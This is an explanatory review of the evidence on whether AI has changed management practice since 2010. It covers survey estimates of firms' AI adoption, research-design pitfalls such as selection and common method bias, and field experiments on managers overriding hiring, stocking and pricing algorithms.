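# Has artificial intelligence changed management practice? The evidence since 2010

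## What would show that AI has changed management?

Management means deciding what a firm's people, money and equipment should do, and checking that it happens. Computers have helped with parts of this work for decades, mostly by keeping records and adding them up. After 2010 they also began to supply judgements, as machine-learning systems, which find patterns in past data, spread through ordinary business software. Firms used these systems to forecast sales, score loan applicants and rank job candidates. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, managers with no technical training could ask a computer in plain language for a report or a job advertisement. Systems that carry out a whole task by themselves followed.

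Many writers expect AI to change how firms work. *The impact of artificial intelligence on management practice* (Shtepa, Bao and Osiyevskyy, 2023), for example, argues that AI lets managers look for the best choice instead of settling for one that is good enough. That may be right, but it is a prediction, and testing it requires clear definitions, because "AI" covers several quite different tools and people use "changed" to mean at least four different things.

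### Management and AI, defined

Management practice means the regular way a firm sets targets, monitors work, makes decisions, allocates resources and handles people. An area manager for a chain of bakeries who visits every shop on Monday and compares last week's sales with the target is following a management practice. The owner's decision to close one failing shop becomes a practice only if the chain would handle the next failing shop in the same way.

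Structured management refers more narrowly to explicit, regular routines for monitoring, targets and incentives. In the bakery chain, it would mean that each shop posts its sales and waste figures every day, the shop manager knows the quarterly target, and a bonus depends on meeting it. An owner who drops in whenever something feels wrong is also managing, perhaps well, but with little structure. Researchers measure the degree of structure with questionnaires such as the US Management and Organizational Practices Survey.

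Predictive AI means machine-learning systems that estimate an unknown quantity, such as how many loaves a shop will sell on Saturday. Generative AI means systems, mostly large language models, that produce text, speech, images or code on request. For example, a shop manager might have a chatbot draft the advertisement for a weekend assistant. An AI agent is a generative system that uses tools to carry out a task of several steps, with little human input between steps. An agent might read a complaint about a birthday cake, look up the order, check the refund rule, issue the refund and write to the customer.

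A result about one of these technologies does not carry over to the others. A forecasting system from 2015 and a chatbot from 2023 make different kinds of errors, and managers use them differently, so every finding should be reported with the date and type of the technology.

### Four meanings of "change"

A signed contract or a "yes" in a survey is enough to show that a firm has an AI tool, but it shows very little else. *Understanding AI Adoption in Organizations* (Yalcinkaya and Bidwell, 2026), a review of 197 scholarly articles, distinguishes acceptance, which is employees' willingness to use AI; adoption, the firm's decision to acquire and install it; and usage, how often and how intensively people work with it. The review concludes that adoption does not guarantee meaningful usage. For example, a bakery chain can pay for a system that forecasts bread sales for years while its shop managers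 go on ordering from memory.

The next possibility is that managers make decisions differently. For example, a shop manager who would have ordered 80 loaves sees the forecast and orders 60. Software like this, which recommends an action that a person may accept or change, is called decision support, and an override is when the manager changes or rejects the recommendation. To show that decisions changed, a researcher needs a record of what the system recommended and what the manager ordered, and an estimate of what the manager would have ordered without the recommendation. The estimate is the hardest part, because a manager who accepts every recommendation may have been about to order the same number anyway. The acceptance rate can therefore be high even if no decisions changed.

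A firm may also change its routines or its structure. The chain might move ordering from the shops to head office, drop the weekly ordering call, stop judging shop managers on waste, or give each area manager twenty shops where ten used to be the limit. It might adopt algorithmic management, in which software takes over supervisors' work of assigning, monitoring or evaluating workers' tasks. Evidence for this comes from organisation charts, job descriptions, payroll counts of managers, or the same management questionnaire given to the same firms before and after. Of the four, this fits the phrase "changed management practice" most strictly.

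Finally, results may improve, such as through less waste, fewer empty shelves, higher profit or higher total factor productivity (output relative to all measured inputs, labour and capital together). To show this, a researcher needs the accounts and a credible estimate of what the results would have been without the tool.

Each of these needs its own evidence because any one of them can happen without the others. If the central bakery delivers only in trays of 24, forecasts of 50 and 70 loaves both lead to an order of three trays, so a much better forecast does not change the order. Results can also improve while management stays the same. Staff who answer customers' letters faster with a chatbot may still have the same supervisor, targets and bonus scheme. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on generative AI and work, reports that traditional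 corporate settings often show minimal organisational change despite gains in individual productivity. And a firm that cuts a layer of managers to save money can name AI as the reason, even if the tool had little to do with it.

### Why adopters look better even when AI does nothing

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't can make AI appear to improve results even when it has no effect. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI does not affect productivity, and that 100 well-managed firms score 110 on a productivity index while 100 other firms score 100. The well-managed firms are also keener on new technology, so 40 of them adopt AI, against 10 of the others. The 50 adopters then average 108 and the 150 non-adopters average 104, but the difference comes entirely from the quality of their management.

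| | Well-managed firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity, with or without AI | 110 | 100 |
| Firms that adopt AI | 40 | 10 |
| Firms that do not | 60 | 90 |

The 50 adopters average (40 × 110 + 10 × 100) ÷ 50 = 108, and the 150 non-adopters average (60 × 110 + 90 × 100) ÷ 150 = 104. Adopters are four points ahead and every figure is accurate, but AI had no effect. The gap exists only because 80% of the adopters are well managed, compared with 40% of the non-adopters. This problem is called selection. Firms that choose AI already differ from those that do not, so simply comparing the two groups is misleading.

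Comparing adopters with equally well-managed non-adopters would remove the gap, since well-managed firms score 110 whether or not they use AI. But researchers have only imperfect measures of how well each firm is managed. Suppose a management score classifies four firms in five correctly and misclassifies the fifth, among adopters and non-adopters alike. Among the firms it classifies as well managed, adopters then average 109.4 and non-adopters 107.3. Among the rest, the averages are 105.0 and 101.4. Adjusting for management has shrunk the false effect to about two points in the first group but left most of it in the second. Adjusting for size or industry alone would do worse, unless these happened to track management closely.

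Selection can also make AI look less useful than it is. If struggling firms buy AI in the hope of recovering, adopters will look worse than non-adopters even where the tool helps. Researchers therefore need data on whether well-managed firms adopt first to establish the direction of the error.

### What each kind of study can show

The strength of a study depends largely on how it deals with this problem. In a field experiment, researchers assign a tool at random among real workers, customers or firms in their normal setting. Because the assignment doesn't depend on how good a manager is, the two groups start out alike on average, and any later gap larger than chance would produce comes from the tool. Field experiments provide the best available evidence on changed decisions and on results over the period of the experiment, but much weaker evidence on changes in structure. If researchers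 give a chatbot to half the staff of one call centre, both halves still have the same boss and the same targets, so the experiment can't show whether the firm would eventually need fewer supervisors. To find that out, researchers would have to assign whole sites or firms at random and follow them for years, at far greater cost.

Measured gains also vary with the setting. In their review of generative AI, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put the productivity gains at roughly 20–60% in controlled trials, where participants do a task set by the researchers, and at 15–30% in field experiments. Gains were generally lower still in natural experiments, where researchers study a change that happened for other reasons. They interpret the decline as a sign of difficulties in using the tools in real organisations. The tasks and tools differ between studies, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the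 setting, but a firm's gains are likely to be smaller than those measured in a laboratory.

Many firms will not assign a tool at random but do introduce it in waves, which lets researchers compare changes between branches that have it and branches still waiting. Say the branches that get the tool in March go from 100 to 106 over the year, while those still waiting go from 90 to 94. Comparing the changes removes the starting gap of ten points and gives an estimated effect of 6 − 4 = 2 points. This method assumes that both sets of branches would have changed by the same amount without the tool. However, head offices usually have a reason for the order, and may begin with the branches whose managers are most eager or whose figures are already rising. Researchers can check whether the two sets moved together before March, but not whether they would have continued to do so without the tool.

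A representative survey is the right way to measure how common a tool or routine is. A statistical office draws a random sample from a register of all firms and weights the answers to represent the whole economy. Accurate figures can still differ widely, because some surveys count firms equally and others are employment-weighted, counting each firm in proportion to its number of workers. If one firm with 910 staff uses AI and nine firms with 10 staff each do not, the share is 10% of firms and 91% by employment. A single survey round can't establish cause, but surveying the same firms repeatedly helps to show whether AI or good management came first.

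Executives' reports are good evidence of what executives believe, intend and spend, but poor evidence of AI's effects. The person judging the purchase is often the person who approved it, and a chief executive may have only a vague idea of what staff do with the tool.

Vendor and consultancy surveys rarely use a random sample of firms, and the organisation asking often sells services that depend on the answer. Yalcinkaya and Bidwell quote findings from the consultancy McKinsey that 88% of respondent organisations regularly use AI in at least one business function, and that 90% of surveyed companies have invested in AI while fewer than 40% report measurable gains. The first finding covers only the use of AI among respondents, and the second relies on gains that firms report, which may not have been measured. Such surveys are still useful for learning what firms are trying.

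The results of all these designs depend on when performance is measured. New technology often pays off only when combined with complements, such as training or management routines, that raise its return. Firms spend money on complements before earning any from them, so performance can fall after adoption and rise later, a pattern called the productivity J-curve. A study that stops after one year may catch only the fall, but after ten years the tool being studied is obsolete.

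### A large literature with few tests

Harahap, Mohd Anuar and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Business Management*, counted 2,999 documents on the subject in the Scopus database from 2015 to 2025, with output growing by 47% a year. Aleksic, Åhlström and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolving Landscape of AI in Management Research*, used stricter criteria to select 458 peer-reviewed business and management studies from 1991 to 2025. They found the field fragmented, with researchers working from different assumptions about what AI is. To help address this, they propose separating the development, adoption, use and impact of AI.

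*What We Do Not Know* (Mackenzie, Salgado and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 peer-reviewed studies from January 2023 to September 2024 on the use of GPT, the models behind ChatGPT, in business management. Eleven of them, about a quarter, could offer evidence of what GPT does inside a business, and only seven of those were experiments. Another 15 were position papers or literature reviews. The remaining 16 were empirical but did not study businesses or business people; in most of them, researchers gave the model problems and examined its answers.

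Even the experiments in the collection often fall short of a test, because many researchers built a customised version of GPT for a business task without comparing it with the solution already in use. Of the 42 studies, 28 either did not identify the size of the business or treated size as irrelevant, and none focused on employment. Mackenzie and colleagues conclude that the peer-reviewed evidence was too thin to support any summary statement about how GPT affects business processes. They deliberately left out retail, hospitality, education, medicine and all consultancy reports, and their search predates later models and agents. The count therefore best describes the evidence from the first two years of generative AI, when much confident advice was already circulating.

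The studies that do measure something tend to report benefits. Karountzos (2025), in *The Impact of AI Adoption on Productivity Across FinTech, Retail, and Advanced Manufacturing*, started with 1,493 papers on those three sectors, examined 174 of them closely, and found a predominantly positive outlook. Karountzos warns, though, that most studies showed benefits partly because journals are more likely to publish positive results, and that little research follows firms over time. Agreement among published papers is weak evidence if papers that disagreed went unpublished.

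The evidence is also biased toward well-defined tasks. Over 70% of the generative AI experiments that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed used tasks that were simple and well defined, but managers spend much of their day on tasks where the goal is unclear and the answer depends on what other departments are doing.

### When one person answers for both sides

Researchers in this field commonly survey employees or managers, asking each how much the firm uses AI and how well it performs, and report that the two go together. *AI adoption and perceived organizational performance in Chinese pharmaceutical sales* (Cai and Mohamed Zainal, 2026) is a recent and fairly careful example. It surveyed 335 people in pharmaceutical sales in China in October and November 2025, recruited through professional networks, industry forums and groups on the messaging service WeChat. Respondents rated their own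 motivation and their organisation's AI adoption, efficiency and performance. An adoption score one standard deviation higher went with a performance score about 0.2 standard deviations higher, or nearly 0.4 when indirect links through efficiency and motivation are included.

The research mostly reports an "association", and this caution is justified, first because the same person gives all the ratings. An employee who likes the firm or is having a good week will tend to rate everything higher. One who believes that modern firms do well will rate a modern-seeming firm as successful. People also like their answers to look consistent. Researchers call the resulting distortion common method bias.

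Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues (2024), in *Common Method Bias*, estimated the size of this bias from 233 correlations in 59 published meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. When both measures were of favourable things, such as a good attitude and good performance, the correlation from a single source averaged 165% of the correlation from separate sources. At that ratio, a correlation of 0.20 would appear as 0.33. The middle of the range ran from 109% to 218%. Most of the relationships involved standard topics in workplace psychology, such as leadership and job satisfaction, so surveys about AI may inflate correlations by more or less than this.

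Podsakoff and colleagues list Bozionelos and Simmering (2022), in *Methodological Threat or Myth?*, among the researchers who think the effects of a shared method are exaggerated. These researchers have a point, because a second rater may know less than the first, in which case the separate-source correlation is too low and the ratio overstates the bias. Podsakoff and colleagues also note that a shared method can shrink a correlation or leave it unchanged. But a reader of any single survey cannot tell which of these has happened.

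Researchers commonly use Harman's single-factor test to check for bias from collecting all their data from one source. The test looks for a few dimensions underlying all the questionnaire answers and measures how much of the variation the first one explains. If it is less than half, they take the bias to be minor. *Dynamic Capabilities for AI-Enabled Exploration* (2026), which draws its measures of AI use and of innovation from a single source, reports 28.4% and treats this as reassuring, along with two further checks. Howard and colleagues (2024) examined the test across 1,619 sources and found that the share explained by the first dimension did not differ between studies with one source and studies with several. It varied with incidental features, such as the number of questions. A low share therefore cannot show that a study is free of single-source bias.

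A researcher could fix this part of the problem by taking AI use from software logs and performance from audited accounts, but two others would remain. A questionnaire filled in once cannot show whether AI improved the firm or a firm that was already doing well had money to spend on AI. Cai and Mohamed Zainal also recruited only people who already used AI at work, so the survey has no comparison group without it. Respondents differ only in how thoroughly they feel their firm has adopted AI, and well-run firms may well be more thorough about everything. In the invented example above, the adopters came out four points ahead even though every productivity figure was exact and none came from a questionnaire.

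## How many firms use AI, and for which management tasks?

Data-driven management spread through American factories well before AI did. *The Rapid Adoption of Data-Driven Decision-Making* (Brynjolfsson and McElheran, 2016) reports that the share of manufacturing plants relying heavily on data to make decisions nearly tripled, from 11% in 2005 to 30% in 2010, with large plants leading the way. The figures come from a Census Bureau survey in which managers answered for both years at once, so the 2005 figure depends on their memory. The survey measured a management practice rather than the use of a particular technology, so a plant could qualify if its manager tracked a dozen indicators on a spreadsheet and acted on them.

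AI stayed rare for much longer. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 3.2% of US firms used it in 2019, or 12.6% when firms are weighted by employment, which means that some large firms used AI and very few others did. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that only 3.7% of firms used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, ten months after the release of ChatGPT. Evidence on AI in management from the 2010s therefore comes from a small and unusual group of firms.

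### The Census Bureau's AI supplement

The best source on how many US firms use AI now is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. It goes to a sample of about 1.2 million employers outside farming, each of which receives it every 12 weeks for a year. From November 2025 to February 2026, the survey included a supplement on AI. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers from about 117,000 businesses, roughly 10% of those asked.

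With so many replies, sampling error is tiny, but the 90% of firms that didn't reply could bias the estimate. If they used AI at half the rate of those that did, the true share would be about 10% instead of 18%. A large bias is less likely because the survey mostly covers ordinary business conditions such as sales, prices and staffing, so a firm's feelings about AI are unlikely to affect whether it replies, as they might for a questionnaire with AI in its title.

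According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 18% of firms had used AI in some business function in the previous two weeks. Weighted by employment, the share was 32%. Use reached 50–60% among very large firms in information, professional services and finance. Retail was at the low end, at about 14%, in a later round of the same survey reported in the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

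The Bureau also asked about 15 business functions. Among firms that use AI, 52% used it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in IT. Finance and human resources were also on the list, and neither exceeded 41%. Sourcing, production and distribution came lowest. This ranking partly reflects which firms adopt AI. Consultancies, which need to win clients but hold no stock, use it far more than shops and factories do. The low figure for sourcing means that the typical AI-using firm in 2026 isn't using AI for demand forecasting and stock control, as retailers and manufacturers do with predictive AI. It doesn't mean that AI is useless for ordering stock.

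Bonney and colleagues found that most adopters also use AI narrowly, with 57% using it in three functions or fewer. Among firms whose employees used generative AI, 85% reported using it for writing or editing, 50% for searching for information or technical help, and 47% for analysing documents. Managers often do these tasks, but so do most other office workers, and the survey doesn't separate the two.

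Two of the published figures seem to clash. If 18% of firms use AI and 52% of those use it for sales and marketing, then about 9% of all firms do so. Yet Garcia Luna (2026), in *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*, reports about 15% of all firms from the same supplement. The question wording, reproduced in the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, probably explains the difference. The Bureau asked about AI use in general over the last two weeks, but about each function over the last six months. If the 15% is 52% of the firms that used AI in at least one function in those six months, then about 29% of firms probably did so. That would mean a good many firms try AI, or use it now and then, without using it in a given fortnight.

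There is less evidence that firms have reorganised around AI than that they use it. Nationally, 10% of AI-using firms said AI had replaced a task that an employee used to do, and 16% said it had replaced existing software or equipment. About half reported none of the effects on tasks that the Bureau listed, so the widely quoted finding that 66% of users rely on AI solely to help with existing tasks must describe the firms that reported some effect, not all users. In North Carolina, where firms' answers are close to the national ones, most AI-using businesses had made no operational changes to support AI. The businesses that did make changes mostly developed new workflows or trained current staff.

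Even fewer firms report job cuts. According to Tabarrok, 2.0% of firms said AI had decreased their total employment over the previous six months, 2.3% said it had increased it, and 95.7% said it had not changed it. Two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI, the figures were 2.6%, 2.8% and 94.6%. Because the question is about total employment, a firm that cut three supervisors and hired three salespeople would answer "no change".

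### Why other surveys find 69% or more

Yotzov and colleagues report that 69% of firms use AI, while the McKinsey survey mentioned earlier gives 88%. The first is a serious estimate, from four teams, three of them at central banks, that put the same questions to almost 6,000 chief executives, finance directors and other senior managers between November 2025 and January 2026. The figure was 78% in the US, 71% in the UK, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia. The 69% is an average of these, weighted by the number of replies to each survey, so it isn't the rate of AI use in any actual population of firms.

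*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares the American part of this work with the Census survey and a survey of individual workers. The table adds the employment-weighted Census figure from Bonney and colleagues. All the numbers date from the end of 2025 or the first weeks of 2026.

| Survey | Who answers | What the figure measures | Result |
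|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Someone at the business, often not an executive | Share of firms using AI in the last two weeks | 18% |
| The same | The same | The same, employment-weighted | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Individual workers | Share of the workforce using generative AI at work | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior executives | Firms using large language models, employment-weighted | 54% |
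| The same | The same | Firms using any AI, employment-weighted | 78% |

Allen thinks the estimates differ mainly because the surveys sample different firms and count different things. In the United States, firms with fewer than 50 staff make up 95% of all firms and employ 27% of workers, while those with 250 or more make up 0.9% and employ 56%. Nearly 90% of the Census replies come from firms with fewer than 50 staff, against 38% of the replies to the executive survey. The executive survey's 78% is therefore closer to the share of employees who work at a firm that uses AI somewhere than to the share of firms that use AI, though people often quote it as the share of firms.

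Weighting by employment appears to explain less than half of the gap between the Census estimate and the 78% figure. It raises the Census estimate from 18% to 32%, which closes 14 of the 60 points. No other set of weights would close the gap, since even very large firms in the sectors that use AI most reach only 60–70% in the Census data when weighted by employment. Uncertainty among respondents doesn't explain the gap either, since Allen notes that 10–11% answer "do not know", and counting all of them as users would raise the 18% to only about 29%.

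The surveys' different definitions of use explain some more of the gap. The Bureau asks a yes-or-no question about the last two weeks. The executives saw a list of technologies, including text generation, visual content, data processing with machine learning, robotics and autonomous vehicles, and ticked those their firm was using. People shown a list remember uses they would otherwise forget, such as the machine learning inside a warehouse camera. Allen adds that the Census survey began with deliberately strict wording, and its regular respondents may still think that only substantial use counts.

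British data allow a rough check on the list explanation. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) also counts firms that use at least one of a set of AI technologies, and its set closely resembles the one the executives saw. It found that 35% of firms with 10 or more staff used AI in June 2026. In the Bank of England's panel of executives, which also covers firms with 10 or more staff, the figure was already 71% about six months earlier. Weighting may again explain some of that gap, but even among firms with 250 or more staff, the ONS figure was only 49%. A good part of the difference therefore seems to come from who answers, or who agrees to join a panel.

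Yotzov and colleagues regard executives as the better informants because they can see the whole firm. They also show that sales and employment reported by their US and UK panels closely follow national statistics, which supports the panels' general reliability but doesn't test their answers about AI. Allen suggests that executives may instead be less reliable, because they may now feel pressure to report AI use as proof that they are pursuing efficiency. In the first months after ChatGPT's release, when companies worried about security, the pressure was probably not to report it. Nobody has measured this effect. An executive could also correctly tick "text generation" when only two people in marketing use a chatbot.

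McKinsey's 88% figure is weaker evidence than any of these. Yotzov and colleagues point out that it comes from a paid internet survey, where it is unclear whether the respondents are executives. Yotzov's team recruited its own American and British panels by telephone to confirm each person's position, and did not pay them.

The Census figure is the right measure of the share of American businesses that use AI, as Allen also concludes. The executives' 78% works better as an upper limit on the share of employees who have some access to AI through their firm.

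### The change of question, and the latest figures

Until autumn 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services", so a firm that used a chatbot only for its advertising or accounts could correctly answer no. In November 2025 the Bureau changed the wording to "any of its business functions", and the share of firms reporting AI use rose from 10% in September to 17.3%, as Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organisation, reports. If a chart joins the two series, most of the jump comes from the new wording, although reported use has grown steadily within each series.

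The share of firms using AI had reached 24.6% by the two weeks ending October 4, 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's page that reproduces the Census series. At the time of the supplement, respondents' forecasts implied a share of about 22% within six months, and in July 2026 it was nearly 22%. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged six rounds of the survey up to early October and found that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more staff used AI. Among firms with one to four staff the share was 23.3%, slightly higher than among those with five to nine.

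Willison also noticed that the question changed again on October 19, 2026. Following an executive order, the Bureau now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and notes that the term was formerly AI. The first two results under this wording were 24.2% and 25.0%, the second for the two weeks ending November 1. They show no obvious break from earlier results, but two rounds are too few to rule one out.

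European statistical offices generally leave out firms with fewer than 10 staff, which makes their figures higher than a count of all firms would be. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of firms with 10 or more staff used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year before, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). In Cyprus, the figure was 9%. Finland is far ahead, with 55% of enterprises using AI in spring 2026, up 17 points in one year, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). Use is growing so fast that 2025 figures are a poor guide to 2026.

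The share of firms using AI has grown much more than the extent to which each firm uses it. In the ONS survey, the average AI-using firm had 1.4 of the listed technologies in late 2023 and 1.6 in June 2026. Only 10% of users with 10 or more staff said they used AI extensively, and 15% said that more than half their employees used it in their daily work. The ONS asked the last two questions for the first time in 2026 and treats the answers as early indications. In a European Commission survey of small and medium-sized firms, most users of AI or algorithmic management also called their use limited and experimental, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026).

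### How much executives use AI themselves

Yotzov and colleagues also asked their respondents how long they personally used AI in a typical working week. The answers came in bands:

| Time per week | Share of executives |
|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| Up to 1 hour | 41% |
| 1 to 5 hours | 24% |
| More than 5 hours | 7% |

The researchers assigned a number of hours to each band and estimated an average of about 1.5 hours a week. That is under 4% of a 40-hour week, and most executives work longer. The average varied little between countries, from 1.4 hours in Britain and Germany to 1.7 in the United States. Chief executives used AI more than finance directors and other senior managers did. American employees, asked the same question in December 2025, reported about 1.8 hours.

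People know their own habits better than their firm's, so this is probably the most reliable number in the study. It also fits with the finding that around nine in ten of the same executives saw no effect of AI on employment or productivity over the previous three years. But the number is going out of date. In Britain, where the Bank of England had also asked the question in early 2025, the average rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours in less than a year, and the share of executives who never used AI fell from 45% to 25%. Brief use can also be influential. Ten minutes with a chatbot before deciding whether to close a site could matter more than five hours of tidying up emails, and the survey didn't record what executives used the time for.

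### What "used for strategy" can mean

Of the firms that use AI, 45% use it in strategy and business development, but the survey can't establish whether those firms let AI help choose their markets or plan their investments.

The category joins two activities. Strategy in the strict sense means choosing which markets to enter, what to sell and where to invest. Business development usually means finding new customers and partners, which is close to sales. A bakery owner who asks a chatbot whether to open a second shop has used AI for strategy, while one who has it polish a letter to a hotel that might buy bread has used it for business development. Both tick the same box, and the number of each type is unknown.

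A single use in six months by anyone in the business is also enough to count. Allen notes that about 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. Firms that small have no planning department, and their strategy is the owner's informal thinking. Writing, searching and reading documents are by far the most common uses of generative AI, so most of the strategic use is probably of that kind, such as summarizing a competitor's website or drafting a business plan.

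Still, the 45% shows that business owners are willing to use AI in work that touches the direction of the firm, and that they do so more often than in production or purchasing. On the six-month reading above, it comes to roughly 13% of all firms. That is best taken as an upper limit on the share of American firms in which AI had any part in a strategic decision during those months. The Bureau didn't ask whether AI changed the decision, and it counts a firm that consulted a chatbot once the same as one that consults it before every investment.

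## Do decisions improve when managers can overrule the algorithm?

Researchers have to follow individual decisions to find out whether AI improves them. They have done so most often with decision support, where a manager may overrule the software. Firms leave managers this power partly out of caution. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) describes an automated pricing failure that offered thousands of products at one penny and cost many small sellers up to £100,000. Managers may also know something that the software's data don't contain, but they may equally be biased or wrong.

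### When an override pays

Suppose one of the bakery chain's shops is ordering bread for a Saturday. A loaf costs the shop €1 and sells for €3, and unsold loaves go in the bin. The software forecasts sales of 60 loaves and recommends ordering 60. The manager suspects there will be a street festival, in which case customers would buy 100.

| | Festival | No festival |
|---|---|---|
| Order 60 (accept) | €120 | €120 |
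| Order 100 (override) | €200 | €80 |

The override gains €80 if there is a festival and loses €40 if there isn't, so it raises expected profit whenever the chance of a festival is above one in three. A manager who has read the council's road-closure notice and is 90% sure of a festival gains €68 on average by ordering 100. A manager who orders 100 because empty shelves are embarrassing, when the chance of a festival is 10%, loses €28 on average.

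Head office sees the same order from both managers. If three overrides in four come from embarrassment, the average override loses €4. Banning overrides would then save money on average, but it would also give up the €68 that the well-informed manager earns. The average effect of overrides, which most studies measure, therefore depends on the mix of managers and situations in the study. A firm would gain more from knowing which overrides to allow than from knowing the average.

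### Hiring against the test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms hiring for similar low-skilled service jobs, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. A testing company gave applicants an online questionnaire about their skills and personality, and an algorithm turned the answers into a green, yellow or red score. This tool is simpler than the AI interviews some employers now use. Recruiters saw the score but could hire whomever they liked.

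The firms introduced the test in some locations before others, so the researchers could compare changes between locations. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer. The longer stays matter because the median worker left after 99 days, having spent the first few weeks in paid training. The firms had chosen to buy the test, though, so a firm with less use for it might gain less.

Hoffman and colleagues then looked at exceptions, such as when a recruiter hired an applicant the test rated yellow while one rated green from the same pool went without a job. The data don't record whether a recruiter made an exception because of something that came up in the interview or because of prejudice or misjudgement, so the researchers inferred the reason from the results. Recruiters who made more exceptions ended up with worse hires, when they should have had better ones if they overruled the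 test only when they knew better. At the same location and with similar applicants, a recruiter whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time. Testing also increased tenure less where exceptions were common, by only about 9% in a location one standard deviation above the average exception rate.

Recruiters' freedom to overrule the test was not randomly assigned, so other explanations are possible. The data also omit job offers, so a recruiter who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. The result held, however, when the researchers kept only the pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs. They also tracked applicants whom recruiters passed over and then hired in a later month. Passed-over green and yellow applicants stayed 12–14% longer than the red applicants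 hired before them. Passed-over green applicants stayed about 4% longer than the yellow applicants hired before them, but that estimate is too imprecise to be conclusive. Recruiters might also have accepted shorter stays in exchange for more productive workers, but the researchers found no sign of this in the six firms that recorded output per hour.

There is good evidence that these recruiters made many mistaken exceptions, though some exceptions may have been right. The researchers acknowledge that this finding may not extend to skilled work. The workers each did one simple task alone, and the recruiters did not generally supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their errors. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found a similar pattern among judges making bail decisions in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. When they overrode an algorithm, 90% of the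 judges did worse than the algorithm would have.

### Two experiments with car parts

Stocking car parts is hard because a store can hold only a small part of the range and customers won't wait for a back order. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes an experiment at a US retailer whose software flagged poorly performing products for removal from particular stores. The retailer's merchants, the head-office buyers who decide what stores carry, rejected more than half of these recommendations. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, the merchants' overrides were followed in some stores and ignored in a random selection of others. The 12-month experiment covered more than 30,000 products.

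The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but raised it by more than 23% for products new to the market. New products have no sales history for software to learn from, but merchants can ask their suppliers. Manufacturers learn early which parts fail, because owners take cars under warranty to dealers for repairs, and the dealers buy the parts from the manufacturers. In interviews, the merchants confirmed that they talk to suppliers all the time. The overall effect was negative because most car parts are well established.

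Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, studied a spare-parts chain where merchants could change the sales forecast that went into the stock algorithm. The merchants' changes raised profitability by 4.92% compared with full automation.

| | 2020 experiment | 2025 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What merchants could change | The algorithm's decision to remove a product | The forecast on which the algorithm based its decision |
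| What the researchers varied at random | Stores | Products |
| Effect of merchants' changes on profitability | −5.77% | +4.92% |
| Products on which they helped most | New products | New products and those with high margins |

The difference most likely comes from when the merchants intervened. A merchant who vetoes a removal replaces the whole calculation, including the parts that software does better, such as comparing thousands of products across hundreds of stores. A merchant who raises a forecast contributes only a view about demand, and the algorithm still works out what to stock. But neither experiment compared the two arrangements directly. The experiments also differed in products, period and probably software quality, so the gap of more than ten percentage points isn't an estimate of what a firm would gain by switching from one arrangement to the other.

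According to the web appendix by Kesavan and colleagues, every change a merchant makes to a forecast adds some error of its own, so it helps only if it cancels more of the algorithm's error than it adds. Even a merchant with real knowledge can therefore make a forecast worse. In this experiment, merchants' changes added about 2,360 units of variance (a measure of the spread of errors) but cancelled about 4,130, for a net reduction of about 1,770.

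The gains were also uneven. The 10% of products with the highest total margins accounted for two thirds of the net gain in profit, and the top 20% for nearly all of it. Merchants changed the forecasts for roughly four in five low-margin products too, and lost money on some of them. For new products, which made up 3% of the range, their changes cut the average squared forecast error by more than half. For established products, their changes hardly improved accuracy overall but still raised profit on those with high margins, so forecast accuracy alone does not measure the merchants' full contribution.

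### Choosing which overrides to allow

If a few overrides produce most of the benefit, a firm could try to identify the bad ones in advance. Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, has tested this. An algorithm sets its prices by default, and category managers can replace them with lower ones. The managers follow fashion closely and may spot a trend before it appears in the sales data. But they always set the same discount in every country, while the algorithm can vary it. During the period studied, the managers' prices accounted for about 7% of all daily prices and 15% of revenue.

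Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, scored each override by comparing the predicted profit margin at the manager's price with the margin at the algorithm's. In a field experiment with 32,000 products in 12 countries, they blocked a random selection of the overrides with poor scores, which raised profit. In a second experiment, with 650,000 products in eight countries, they blocked overrides regardless of score. Revenue fell and profit did not change significantly. Blocking overrides with good scores lowered profit, while blocking those with poor scores again appeared to raise it, though this time the increase could have been due to chance.

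Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando, but the random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a company's own account of its success. Zalando found a rough way to accept changes like the bakery's festival order and reject those like the order made out of embarrassment. But the score depends on the algorithm's predictions, so it may also reject a change from a manager who has spotted something new.

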